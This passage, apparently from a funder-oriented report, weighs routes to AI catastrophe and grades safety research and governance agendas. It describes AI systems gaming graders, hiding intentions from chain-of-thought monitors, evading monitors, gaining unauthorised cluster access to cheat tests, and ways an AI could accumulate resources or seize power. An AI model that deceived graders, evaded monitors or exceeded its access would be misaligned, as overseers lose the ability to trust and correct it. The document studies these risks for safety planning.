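*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how AI could make coups easier. Forethought, which published the work, says in a summary of the same title that leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the people most likely to attempt a coup, and warns that they could succeed even in established democracies. The summary gives three reasons: AI workers could be loyal to a single leader, AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

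Loyal AI workers matter because a coup normally needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom may refuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* notes that even totalitarian states need humans to staff their security forces, and that those humans can question orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Barak similarly argues that AI systems doing the work of tax inspectors would not leak, blow the whistle or resign if a government sent them after its opponents. A system needs no foresight to obey orders or to carry out an instruction that someone hid in it, so two of the three dangers remain if the premise is true.

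Exclusive access is different, because Davidson and colleagues focus on AI systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. If the premise is true, a general cannot get a better plan from a model than his own staff could write. He might still gain an advantage in hacking or persuasion, where he could test the model's suggestions one at a time.

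The premise makes a sudden AI-assisted coup less likely but far from impossible. It does even less to prevent a slow slide into authoritarian rule, because a government that uses AI to watch its critics can start with one city, see whether the courts object, and adjust. Barak thinks this risk is real partly because legislatures and courts have been much slower than executives to adapt to AI.

A successful coup could also make AI takeover easier. A leader who replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems gives those systems control of the army and the state, which is the hardest thing for them to gain through their own planning. If the systems later prove disloyal, the people who might have stopped them will no longer be in their posts.

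### Gradual disempowerment

Structural risks need no plotter at all. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people could lose their influence while everyone involved pursues ordinary aims:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. In the United States, labour receives about 60 percent of GDP and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
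2. AI systems become cheaper or better than people at most of this work. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't, and states that rely on human officials fear falling behind their rivals.
3. People lose their leverage. A strike achieves little if AI systems can do the work. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to voters, much as governments with large oil revenues do today.
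4. Losses in one area cause losses in another. Companies spend their growing wealth on influencing laws and opinion. If the state shares out AI profits to make up for lost wages, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them.
5. People can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, though they may still vote and may even be rich.

Gradual loss of control happens without anyone planning it, and no step depends on the missing capability. Replacing a clerk or automating a tax office has plenty of precedents, and a firm that does it badly can try again and soon see from its accounts whether the change was profitable. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reaches a similar classification by another method. It treats gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, and describes a pathway from widespread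 use of AI to the loss of paid work and then to people being unable to afford necessities.

The early steps have some empirical support, but the later ones are an extrapolation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real-world use of language models, suggests that people will compete with human-AI teams before they compete with autonomous agents. If these teams outperform people working alone, but the AI's influence distorts the values in their work, important decisions could drift away from human values even while a human still approves them. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) formally models the core loop, with an AI adviser whose advice affects its own later influence. The model shows that the mechanism is coherent, but not that it is strong enough to disempower a society.

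Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the work on coups, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the convincing disempowerment scenarios either require misaligned AI or leave a small group of humans in charge. If wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have strong reasons not to compete themselves out of power, and truthful AI assistants could warn them. He guesses that a future in which alignment is solved but all humans lose power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

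Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, replies in *Also very rough response* that Davidson overestimates how much power the people at the top have. The head of a large institution is often closer to its servant than its master, and an AI system aligned with the institution won't necessarily do what its head wants. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, but the King has little say in how much it collects or where the money goes. Davidson asks why officials would not notice the problem and change the AI's goals. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* applies Kulveit's argument to the idea of giving everyone a loyal AI representative. Such representatives would help a little, but states and corporations pursue their own aims and would have AI too.

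Davidson argues that an AI assistant could warn a president that today's decisions will lead to disaster in fifteen years. To do this, the assistant must predict how untried policies will affect armies, markets and voters, which is counterfactual simulation. If models lack this capability, the argument is weaker because leaders cannot count on the warning. The pressure to automate would continue as before, so gradual disempowerment might be slightly more likely over the same period, although weaker AI would also replace fewer people.

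Davidson's other arguments still hold, and the one about concentrated power is persuasive. A small group of owners and officials could keep control long after everyone else had lost it. This changes the funder's description of the catastrophe more than the case for preventing it. Billions of people would lose their influence whether or not that group kept control, and neither outcome requires an AI system to devise an unprecedented plan.

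In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the gradual accounts leave out resistance. They include feedback that makes matters worse, but little that would slow the process. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička expects conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people it has displaced, and expects outcomes to differ between the United States, Europe and China. *Gradual Disempowerment* considers revolt, but suggests that AI-equipped security forces could predict and suppress it.

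Resistance makes a smooth, worldwide decline less likely, but it doesn't necessarily make the future safer. The conflict could be violent, and Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of advanced AI could cause major upheaval. People could fight over what AI is doing to their jobs even if AI lacks good foresight.

### Many small harms and one shock

Kasirzadeh describes a structural catastrophe that ends in collapse. Her scenario is set in 2040, after separate problems have made one another worse for years. AI-generated falsehoods have ruined public debate, and criminals have taken over household devices and used them to attack infrastructure. Governments watch their citizens closely and have lost the public's trust. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025.

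Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and riots follow. People no longer trust official information, so governments struggle to restore order or cooperate with one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Society could have survived each earlier harm alone, but together they have left it unable to recover from the blackout.

Each harm has a precedent, and nobody needs to intend the combination. The attack on the power grids is the hardest step, since striking three continents at once would be new. But human attackers could plan it, and the argument doesn't depend on an attack of that size. As the system becomes more fragile, a smaller shock can bring it down. If an ordinary hurricane or banking crisis would be enough, this route to catastrophe requires no foresight.

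Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, so a failure in one region can spread everywhere, as Covid-19 did. This explains how a collapse could become global, but not why people could never recover. Covid-19 disrupted nearly every economy, and most of them recovered within a few years. The case that serious harms could accumulate is therefore stronger than the case that they could cause a permanent collapse, and a funder that cares mainly about permanent losses should give this risk less weight.

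She also responds to the objection that such a process is too complex to predict, saying that the complexity is real and calls for better monitoring. That is a reasonable answer for a policymaker, but nobody can yet say how close the world is to a threshold, or whether one exists. The idea has some support from Barak, who works at a leading AI company. He says his guess is that if AI does go badly, the cause will be a combination of this kind, which he calls a "hot mess". He compares it to the First World War, which no party intended to become a four-year global conflict.

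### How AI systems could gain resources

In the structural routes, people hand over power without any AI system trying to get it. AI systems might also accumulate money, computing power, access and influence for themselves. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano explains how this could happen without an overall plan. Training could produce "greedy" patterns of behaviour that tend to expand their own influence, just as competition produces such patterns in economies and ecosystems. Patterns that gain influence become more common, whether or not any system understands why they work.

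Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics without planning to. Most variants fail, but those that survive multiply. AI systems that gained resources this way would not need foresight, because selection would preserve whatever behavior worked. In a small example from the summer's incidents, OpenAI found that training had rewarded agents for probing areas that were off limits.

How well agents can acquire resources depends on the resource, and money has been difficult. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It found suppliers and took orders, but it lost money, selling goods below cost and giving discounts to staff who asked for them. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that newer models with better tools had mostly stopped losing money, though people could still talk them into bad deals. In one of the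 2026 incidents, Claude Mythos 5 failed to raise money for a phone number, but other agents have earned enough cryptocurrency to keep themselves running.

These examples suggest that agents can earn small sums and improve with practice, as one would expect of a task where feedback is quick and failures do little damage. They don't show that an AI system could build a fortune. A shop in an AI company's office has unusually friendly customers, and a large business draws the attention of tax inspectors, banks and competitors. The law is also an obstacle, and Davidson sees no reason why competition would push people to let AI systems own capital, since an owner can let an AI invest freely and still keep the profits.

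Agents can get computing power by renting servers, if they have money, or by gaining unauthorised access. They have been much better at gaining access than at getting money. In the largest of the 2026 incidents, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster after many failed attempts, from which they lost almost nothing. They did it to cheat on a test, so the incident is evidence that agents can gain this access, but not that they want to accumulate resources. An agent that did want resources could have used the same methods.

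People will probably grant AI systems most of their access. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) expect growing economic and strategic pressure to use AI systems in high-stakes settings and to give them broader permissions. An agent that manages a company's suppliers needs the company's bank details, and one that defends a power grid must be able to switch parts of it off. More advanced systems might also persuade poorly informed users to grant unnecessary permissions. AI systems also gain influence as people come to rely on advice that has usually been good.

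Judged by the four questions, resource accumulation barely depends on the missing capability. It may not involve a plan, and any plan would consist of familiar steps that a system can repeat and correct. Lacking the capability does limit how much a system can accumulate in secret, because a system that predicts people poorly is more likely to alarm them. But this limit doesn't matter where people willingly grant the access.

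### From accumulation to takeover

If accumulation can end in takeover, the premise lowers the chance of sudden takeover proportionally more than the chance of takeover overall. Suppose the premise again cuts the chance of sudden takeover from 4 percent to 1 percent, a 75 percent reduction, while the chance of gradual takeover stays at 3 percent. Ignoring any overlap, the total chance of takeover falls from 7 percent to 4 percent, a 43 percent reduction. If one in ten of the cases that avoided sudden takeover later ended in gradual takeover, the total would be 4.3 percent, a 39 percent reduction.

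The argument works only if accumulation can reach a point of no return. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a strict standard for this. People must have lost their influence and permanently lost every realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on AI, temporary delegation and a limited interruption of control are not enough. A country whose tax office cannot work without AI has a serious problem, but it can still hire and train people.

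On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. By then, people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems together would be powerful enough to stop anyone from reversing the change. No single act of delegation would have been decisive. The number is an illustration, and the argument requires only that AI systems do most of the work and control most of the means of force.

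Stix and colleagues describe loss of control in two stages. Society first enters a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced AI systems have, or could get, enough access and capability to cause loss of control. Misalignment or a malfunction then triggers the loss of control. Stix and colleagues think a society in this state is highly unlikely to avoid such a threat forever, but they give no probabilities, and the threat could take a very long time to appear. Still, their argument shows why foresight matters less once access is widespread, because a system that already runs the power grid doesn't need a plan to get into it, and a malfunction can cause harm without any planning.

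In the discussion of *Also very rough response*, a critic of Kulveit's comparison with the monarchy argues that the final stage of a gradual takeover would still involve a struggle, and that winning it would take foresight. English kings lost their power through open conflict. Parliament's supporters fought and beheaded Charles I, and others later overthrew James II. If people resist AI systems as fiercely as kings resisted parliaments, gradual takeover might end in the kind of contest that current models are bad at.

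The same history also shows that such a contest can allow more than one attempt. The monarchy returned after Charles I's death with some new restrictions, and a later generation still transferred most of the Crown's power to Parliament. A side that keeps its money, supporters and place in the economy after a defeat can learn from it and try again. AI systems that society relied on too heavily to switch off would be in a similar position. Gradual takeover therefore depends partly on the missing capability, but much less than sudden takeover does.

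A takeover that ends quickly is not necessarily sudden in the sense used here. Christiano's 2019 account includes influence-seeking patterns that spread slowly and then cause an abrupt breakdown. The last stage might take a week, but the takeover is still gradual if the systems reached that position through years of ordinary steps and needed no unprecedented plan to finish. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said that removing almost any single factor he discussed would still leave some risk. This fits the view that poor foresight reduces the risk of takeover without eliminating it.

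Models may also gain the missing capability while they are still accumulating access. A model that gains it in year five could start with all the access that companies and governments had given its predecessors, so its takeover plan could be shorter and have fewer uncertain steps. This argument about accumulation holds if people keep granting access faster than they learn to withdraw it.

The table applies the four questions to each route. The ratings are judgements about how much of the risk the premise would remove, and they don't rank the routes by likelihood or severity.

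| Route | Dependence on the missing capability | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | High | The AI must supply a new plan, with one attempt and late feedback |
| Cyber misuse | Low | People supply the plan, and attackers can retry and learn within seconds |
| Biological misuse by known methods | Low | People supply the plan and the AI acts as a tutor; materials and skill remain obstacles |
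| Misuse that needs an untestable invention | Partial | The AI must predict something untried, though human experts may help |
| Sudden AI-assisted coup | Partial | A person can plan it and loyal AI needs no foresight, but superhuman strategy would help |
| Slow slide into authoritarian rule | Low | Leaders can proceed by familiar steps and adjust to opposition |
| Gradual disempowerment | Low | Nobody needs a plan; competition rewards each ordinary step |
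| Accumulative collapse | Low | Familiar harms combine, and a modest shock may be enough |
| Resource accumulation | Low | Agents can repeat familiar methods, and people grant much of the access |
| Gradual takeover | Partial | Most steps are ordinary and repeatable, but overcoming resistance may take foresight |

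## Which technical research loses value and which gains

Most research grants reduce more than one risk, so before the funder cuts a line of research, it has to work out how much of that research's value comes from reducing risks that are lower if the premise is true.

### How to grade an agenda

An agenda's residual value is the share of its value that remains if the premise is true. To estimate it, the funder lists the routes to catastrophe that the agenda would make less likely. For each route *i*, it writes down the chance of catastrophe if the premise is false (*r*ᵢ), the fraction of that chance the agenda would remove (*e*ᵢ), and the route's dependence on the missing capability (*d*ᵢ). If the catastrophes are equally bad, the residual value is

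Σ *e*ᵢ*r*ᵢ(1 − *d*ᵢ) / Σ *e*ᵢ*r*ᵢ.

One example is a programme that develops monitoring for AI agents. The numbers below are invented, but the dependences fit the ratings given to each route earlier.

| Route | Chance if premise false | Fraction removed | Points removed if premise false | Dependence | Points removed if premise true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | 4% | 5% | 0.20 | 75% | 0.05 |
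| Gradual takeover | 3% | 5% | 0.15 | 40% | 0.09 |
| Cyber misuse | 5% | 6% | 0.30 | 10% | 0.27 |
| Total | | | 0.65 | | 0.41 |

The residual value is 0.41/0.65, or about 63 percent. This assumes that monitoring works equally well in both cases, which is probably too pessimistic because agents with poor foresight make more of the mistakes that a monitor can catch. If the programme could remove 15 percent of the smaller sudden-takeover risk, the residual value would rise to about 78 percent.

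An agenda with a high residual value can still be a bad investment. A project that removes 0.02 points of risk whether or not the premise is true keeps all its value, but the monitoring programme removes twenty times as much risk even after losing some of its value. The funder can use the grades to see whether an agenda's value rises or falls relative to the others. It rises if the agenda's residual value is above the average for the work the funder already funds. For a funder that spends mostly on preventing takeover, that average might be about half.

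### Theory for superintelligent agents

Some researchers try to work out mathematically how an agent far more intelligent than people would behave. They ask, for example, whether an agent can pursue a goal and still let people switch it off, and whether its goals would survive if it rewrote its own code. If this work removed 5 percent of the risk of sudden takeover and 1 percent of the risk of gradual takeover, it would lose about 70 percent of its value on the same figures, more than any other agenda.

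Theory's loss of value matters less than it seems, because theoretical results take a long time to become usable. If a result takes fifteen years, theory would lose most of its value only if the missing capability stayed absent for all fifteen, which is unlikely. A funder who sees a 12 percent chance of it staying absent for four years can hardly see more than a few percent for fifteen. The other reasons to doubt theory, chiefly that it may never produce anything engineers can use, don't depend on what current models lack.

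### Reward hacking and training incentives

Developers train advanced models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that scored well. Models often learn to score well in ways nobody intended. Researchers who work on training incentives study what the graders actually reward and what lasting dispositions models acquire as a result.

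A model that does what its developers want behaves the same as a model that does whatever its grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards the right things. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told the two apart by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. One copy read that graders reward finishing the task while the company's leadership values honesty, and the other read the reverse. Both copies then faced a task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The more a model's behaviour follows what it believes graders reward, the more the model is seeking reward. An earlier design, which described only one authority's wishes, failed because models assumed that the other authorities wanted the same thing.

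The researchers applied the method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed only at capability. An early version broke its promise 40 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. In a late version, the rates were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. These versions had no safety training and the tasks involved coding, so the figures are not estimates for the products people use.

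The experiment follows the same logic as the rat experiment with the spoiled food. The late version changed its behaviour when its beliefs about the reward changed, without receiving any new rewards, which looks more like working out consequences than like habit. This is only weak evidence against the view that training gives models only habits, because the inference takes one step in a familiar setting, while a plan to seize a country would take hundreds in an unfamiliar one.

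Evolutionary biology helps to explain why training spreads such traits. If training reproduces attempts in proportion to their reward *w*, then in one round the average level of a trait *z* changes by

Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*,

where *w̄* is the average reward. This is the main term of the Price equation. Suppose half of a model's attempts begin with a search for the grader's code, and 60 percent of those succeed, compared with 40 percent of the others. The covariance is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.5, so the share of attempts that include the search rises from 50 to 60 percent. After ten such rounds it exceeds 98 percent, although the grader never rewarded the search itself.

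*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates the effect in a small artificial system. A trait that did not affect the reward became more common when it happened to accompany good actions and less common when it accompanied bad ones. A trait that never appeared in any attempt could not spread. Through this mechanism, training cannot select for takeover planning until a model shows at least some of it, but it could then quickly amplify a rare tendency.

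Teun van der Weij and co-authors want to measure these pressures in the training of real language models. Their framework, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), predicts that, with computing power held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work on every task, such as seeking reward by working out what the grader will score highly, over tricks that suit only one kind of task. *Physics of RL* finds the same in a toy mathematical model, where enough variety in training makes reward-seeking reasoning dominant even if it is rare at the start. This is a problem for developers because, when a model has learned the wrong lesson, they usually try to correct it by training on more kinds of example.

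It is much harder to predict how far a bad lesson will spread. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst-designed tasks it could find. According to *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, this version cheated constantly but was no worse than the ordinary model when a normal user asked for help with a crime. It did help when the prompt said that a grader would score the answer and the grader was plainly visible. But the essay also describes a 2025 experiment by Owain Evans and colleagues in which training a model to write insecure code made it immoral in general. OpenAI found that good lessons can spread too, as rewarding a few beneficial traits broadly improved a model's behaviour.

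A model can misbehave without planning to seize power. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so to get a better score on a test. A model that has learned to satisfy graders may also hand in engineering calculations or safety research that only looks right, and the more work people delegate, the fewer of these errors they will catch. If the premise is false, the same tendency is more dangerous, because a system with good foresight might try to take over the process that scores it. Research on training incentives therefore addresses both misconduct that is already happening and the takeover that the premise makes less likely. If the premise is true, this research keeps perhaps 80 to 90 percent of its value.

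### Tests for scheming

A scheming model hides its real aims and works towards them while appearing to cooperate. Testers look for scheming by putting a model in a situation where deception would help it and watching what it does. If sudden takeover needs capabilities current models lack, some of these tests lose far more value than others. Waiting for years and then striking takes foresight, but lying about finished work or deliberately failing a test of dangerous skills doesn't. Overall, this testing might keep 50 to 60 percent of its value.

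The bigger problem with these tests is that models recognise them, and they would do so with or without the missing capability. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model can do well on any alignment test if it correctly guesses what the grader wants. OpenAI found that, by the end of training for capability, some of a model's reasoning about its own tests was so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was being tested. A model could also recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that obeying a dangerous instruction would earn the reward. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon is much more aware of being tested than earlier Gemini models. The evidence on how much this distorts its results is mixed.

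The funder would therefore do better to pay for improved tests than for more of the existing ones. Uuk and colleagues recommend tests that observe deceptive behaviour over tests that ask a model about itself, because a model may answer such questions from memorised text. They also note that tests of persuasion and autonomous replication help in assessing the risk of misuse. It is useful to know that a model can talk a bank clerk into revealing a password, whether the idea came from a gang or from the model. These tests keep nearly all their value, so a funder that accepts the premise can move money towards them without closing any testing teams.

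### Interpretability and written reasoning

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, and can reveal things the model never writes down. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings on two of its models. In about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader, though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. With Claude Fable 5, researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader. The model's behaviour then changed and its training reward fell, which is good evidence that the representation had been influencing its behaviour.

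Such methods could also uncover a loyalty that someone has hidden in a model, or show whether a model has an accurate map of some part of the world, as they did for the taxi network. These uses still matter if the premise is true, so the methods keep about 70 to 80 percent of their value. The main doubt is whether they will become reliable enough to use as evidence, which doesn't depend on the premise.

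For now, reading what a model writes while it works is easier, as long as training doesn't teach the model to hide its intentions. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025), researchers rewarded agents partly for reasoning that looked honest to a monitor. Light pressure of this kind could make agents both more capable and better behaved, but strong pressure taught them to hide their intentions and keep cheating. Because it is hard to tell when this hiding has begun, developers may have to avoid putting strong pressure on the reasoning and accept some loss of performance.

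Readable reasoning is especially useful if models have poor foresight. According to Mowshowitz, Argon can often evade a monitor that reads its reasoning, but doing so makes it worse at hard tasks, and planning a takeover would be a very hard task. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) describes tests of whether a model could evade monitors on problems that require difficult reasoning. The team is also preparing for a time when written reasoning no longer reveals much. A funder can treat interpretability research partly as insurance against that loss, but has to fund it early because the work takes years.

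### Monitoring and containment

AI control researchers assume that a model may misbehave however it was trained, so they work on safeguards outside the model. They restrict what an agent can access, record what it does, look for suspicious patterns and make sure that someone can stop it. In the worked example, the residual value was between 63 and 78 percent.

Which research gains value depends largely on whether an agent can try again after it fails. A monitor that catches nine attempts in ten will usually stop a plan that allows only one attempt. But if an agent can try thirty times without consequences, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds in getting past the monitor is about 96 percent. If current agents rely on persistence because they lack foresight, research on what happens after an alarm gains the most value. This research covers who receives the alarm, how fast they act,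 and whether they remove the cause before restarting the system.

Developers increasingly use one AI model to watch another, which would help little if the two conspired. Barak argues in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that current models show only "bounded misalignment", meaning that they may misunderstand an instruction or carry it out by forbidden means but don't secretly pursue an unrelated goal. If so, a monitor with different instructions would share no goal with the model it watches, and developers could safely use a monitor stronger than that model. The summer's incidents partly support him. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together, but they had been given the same problems, and some that disapproved left.

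Højmark and colleagues count a monitor as a kind of grader, so a reward-seeking model may behave well only where it believes it is being monitored. A simple monitor that covers every internal test could then prevent more harm than a sophisticated one that covers only the released product.

### Safeguards against misuse

To prevent misuse, developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, screen conversations, watch accounts for suspicious use and remove dangerous material from training data. People supply the plans in most misuse, so this work keeps about 90 percent of its value. The benefit of spending another million dollars on it is less clear, because downloadable models soon catch up with closed ones.

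Barak regards refusals as a way to buy time for stronger defences. He puts more weight on detection, because a hostile intelligence officer who has little to lose from a refusal may hesitate if an attempt could expose the whole operation. Detection works only on models that a company hosts. For downloadable models, the experts who met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on research priorities consider filtering the training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove. They also want better methods for permanently removing dangerous knowledge, and studies that measure how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do. Such studies would help the funder because its estimate of misuse risk currently rests mostly on benchmark scores.

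### Tests of planning and world modelling

Tests of long-range planning are worth paying for because they measure the missing capability itself, and the funder doesn't know whether the premise is true. Residual value is therefore the wrong measure for them. Suppose the funder is considering moving $20 million, and a mistake would waste half of it. A $1 million test pays for itself if it has more than a 10 percent chance of preventing that mistake.

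A useful test would resemble the hard part of a takeover without being dangerous. Testers could ask a model to predict how a regulator or a company responded to some unusual action after the model's training data ended. They could also have it play a strategy game against people who adapt, with one attempt and no feedback until late. Testers could also use the contrast from Højmark and colleagues, changing one fact about how an opponent reacts and checking whether the model changes the right part of its plan. If it produces the same plan either way, it is probably repeating a familiar pattern.

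Tests for the missing capabilities could help developers build them, because developers can train on any published benchmark. Testers would therefore have to keep the problems private. A model might also fail on purpose, so a low score is strong evidence that it lacks a capability only if the test would probably have detected it. Even so, testing gains more than any other research agenda from a decision to act on the premise, because the whole reallocation depends on whether models lack these capabilities.

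### Many interacting agents

Agents from different companies increasingly pass work to one another, and a group can fail in ways that testing a single agent would not reveal. Researchers study how groups of agents collude, spread errors or compete destructively, and how to trace an action to the agent responsible. Much of this work concerns structural risk, which can arise even if the agents lack foresight. It also matters for takeover, because the group of agents at OpenAI shared their failures and so achieved something that one agent probably could not have achieved alone.

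The Singapore experts want testers to attack groups of agents together, and they want infrastructure that identifies agents reliably. They reviewed current practice and found that methods for multi-agent systems are less mature than those for single agents. Early grants are therefore more likely to produce new findings, but also more likely to fail. The residual value is high, at 80 to 90 percent, but any estimate of what the money would achieve is unreliable because there is so little experience to base it on.

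### Byrnes's case for staying within alignment

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn as the brain does, accepts that current models lack something important. In 2025 he argued that language models will not become superintelligent, because they get most of their ability by imitating human writing. The human brain shows that a learning system can start out knowing very little and end up doing original science, and Byrnes expects someone to discover how to build AI that learns this way. It might need only about one chip to match a person, and it might appear in a world much like today's. Such an AI would plan towards whatever goals its reward system had given it, without the human habits that language models pick up from text. He expects it to be badly misaligned unless researchers solve the problem beforehand.

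If he is right, the weakness of current models is a reason to redirect alignment funding rather than cut it. The money would go towards aligning a different kind of AI, for example by studying how to design reward systems that produce decent motives. Reassuring tests of language models would also be little evidence of safety, because the dangerous system would not be developed from them.

One critic objected that such an AI would still depend on human industry, because without people to maintain them, power grids would fail within days and the chips would stop. Byrnes replied that the AI could earn or steal a lot of money within weeks, break into computers everywhere, and hire, bribe or threaten people. He added that even without people, an AI running on a chip with a solar panel could use a pair of remote-controlled robots to scavenge more chips and panels. The critic conceded that an AI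 independent of the grid could rebuild industry slowly, but still thought replacing the human economy would take valuable time.

The critic also expected people to catch and punish an AI that was trying to seize power. Byrnes answered that people could have said the same of Stalin. That comparison doesn't obviously help him, since Stalin took years, already held office and inherited a working state, which looks more like a gradual takeover than a sudden one. Another objection was that new technologies start out inefficient, so the first brain-like systems would need huge computing power and would stay at roughly human level for some time, when people could study them. Byrnes expects them to be much more efficient, and notes that running a system takes far less computing power than training it.

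The objections weaken the claim that a takeover would be quick more than the claim that it would happen. For a funder, the weaker point in Byrnes's case is that nobody knows what the new kind of AI he expects will look like, so research on it might fit the wrong design. Events since 2025 have also made his distinction between that AI and current models less clear. Barak points to an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, and Højmark and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can teach models to pursue their graders' approval. Imitating text doesn't explain either result very well. This suggests that the current kind of AI may already be developing some of the ability and misalignment he expected from the new kind. Research on how rewards shape motives would be useful for both kinds, and it is the safest way to act on his argument without relying on its details.

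### Where the next grant should go

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who think of AI as a normal technology, would put additional effort into control. They argue that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and that alignment has received most of the attention. They would fund new methods for more capable agents and also work that turns existing research into tools companies can use. They admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, so by their own reasoning, building those tools matters more than it did a year ago.

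Barak would fund alignment and control together, because being able to trust AI systems helps in almost every bad scenario he considers, including the use of AI to oversee governments. He stresses monitoring throughout training, so that developers notice scheming when it first appears, while models are still bad at it. He expects misalignment either to grow or to shrink from one generation to the next as AI takes over more AI research, and thinks making it shrink depends mostly on investment and execution.

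Christiano's warning about takeover within three years is a reason to study training incentives, because he worries that models are learning to game their grading. It is also a reason to prefer work that produces results soon. Showing developers next year which of their training tasks reward cheating would address his worry better than delivering a theory in 2036.

The Singapore priorities cover a wider range of problems. Most of their headings, including cyber misuse, biological security, child safety and downloadable models, concern harms that don't require an AI system to have foresight. For loss of control, the experts ask for tests that still work when a model recognises them, and for ways to verify AI systems that supervise other AI. A list that more than 100 people can sign tends to include the problem each of them cares about most, so it is better evidence of what is worth funding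 than of what should come first.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Barak mainly about whether it is more useful to improve the model or to build limits around it. The answer depends on whether future models will learn to deceive their monitors. OpenAI's experiments show that models can learn to do this when training puts strong pressure on their written reasoning. This is a reason to put research on training incentives first, because it protects the written reasoning that many monitors rely on. Monitoring and containment tools rank a close second and can be in use sooner.

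The table compares each agenda's residual value with the budget average of about half. Confidence refers to the direction of change, and the percentages are rough judgements.

| Agenda | Residual value | Direction if the premise is true | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory for superintelligent agents | About 30% | Falls sharply, if the capability stays absent as long as the theory takes | Moderate |
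| Tests for scheming | 50–60% | Little change overall; tests that also inform misuse rise | Low |
| Interpretability | 70–80% | Rises slightly | Moderate |
| Reward hacking and training incentives | 80–90% | Rises | High |
| Monitoring and containment of agents | 63–78% | Rises | Moderate |
| Safeguards against misuse | About 90% | Rises, though extra money may achieve little | High |
| Tests of planning and world modelling | Not applicable | Rises most, because the reallocation depends on them | High |
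| Safety of many interacting agents | 80–90% | Rises | Moderate |
| Alignment of brain-like AI | Depends on Byrnes's argument | Rises if he is right; otherwise falls, as theory does | Low |

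## Which governance work loses value and which gains

Governance measures are the laws, standards and institutions that govern what people may do with AI. The funder can grade them by residual value, as it grades research, but a rule that lowers one risk can raise another, which research seldom does. For example, a law that keeps powerful models away from criminals may also keep them away from journalists who investigate ministers. If the premise is true, the risk that such a law lowers may shrink while the risk it raises stays the same.

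The residual values below are rough judgements. The last column compares each one with the budget average of about half.

| Measure | Residual value | Direction if the premise is true |
|---|---|---|
| Pause whose only justification is sudden takeover | About 25% | Falls |
| Limits on using new models for AI research | 40–50% | Falls slightly |
| Screening of DNA orders | About 90% | Rises |
| Faster repair of software | About 90% | Rises |
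| Liability for what agents do | 80–90% | Rises |
| Limits on delegating critical decisions | 80–90% | Rises |
| Rules on agents' accounts and assets | 80–90% | Rises |
| Checks on government use of AI | 70–80% | Rises |
| Incident reporting | 60–70% | Little change |
| Outside evaluation | 60–70% | Little change |
| Security of model weights | 60–70% | Little change |

### Pauses and capability limits

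A pause stops some part of AI development for a time. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak lists six activities that a pause could stop, from training larger models to running the ones people already use. The choice matters because companies that could not train new models but could still sell old ones might compete even harder for customers before the pause ended. A capability limit is narrower because it only forbids training or using models beyond some threshold until adequate safeguards are in place.

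Both measures give researchers more time. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that safety work takes time, and that developers will fail if they don't have enough of it at each stage to make the next stage safe. This holds even if AI systems do most of the safety research. But if current models lack what a sudden takeover needs, researchers already have some of that time, and a pause adds less. On the figures used earlier, a pause that guards only against sudden takeover would lose about three quarters of its value.

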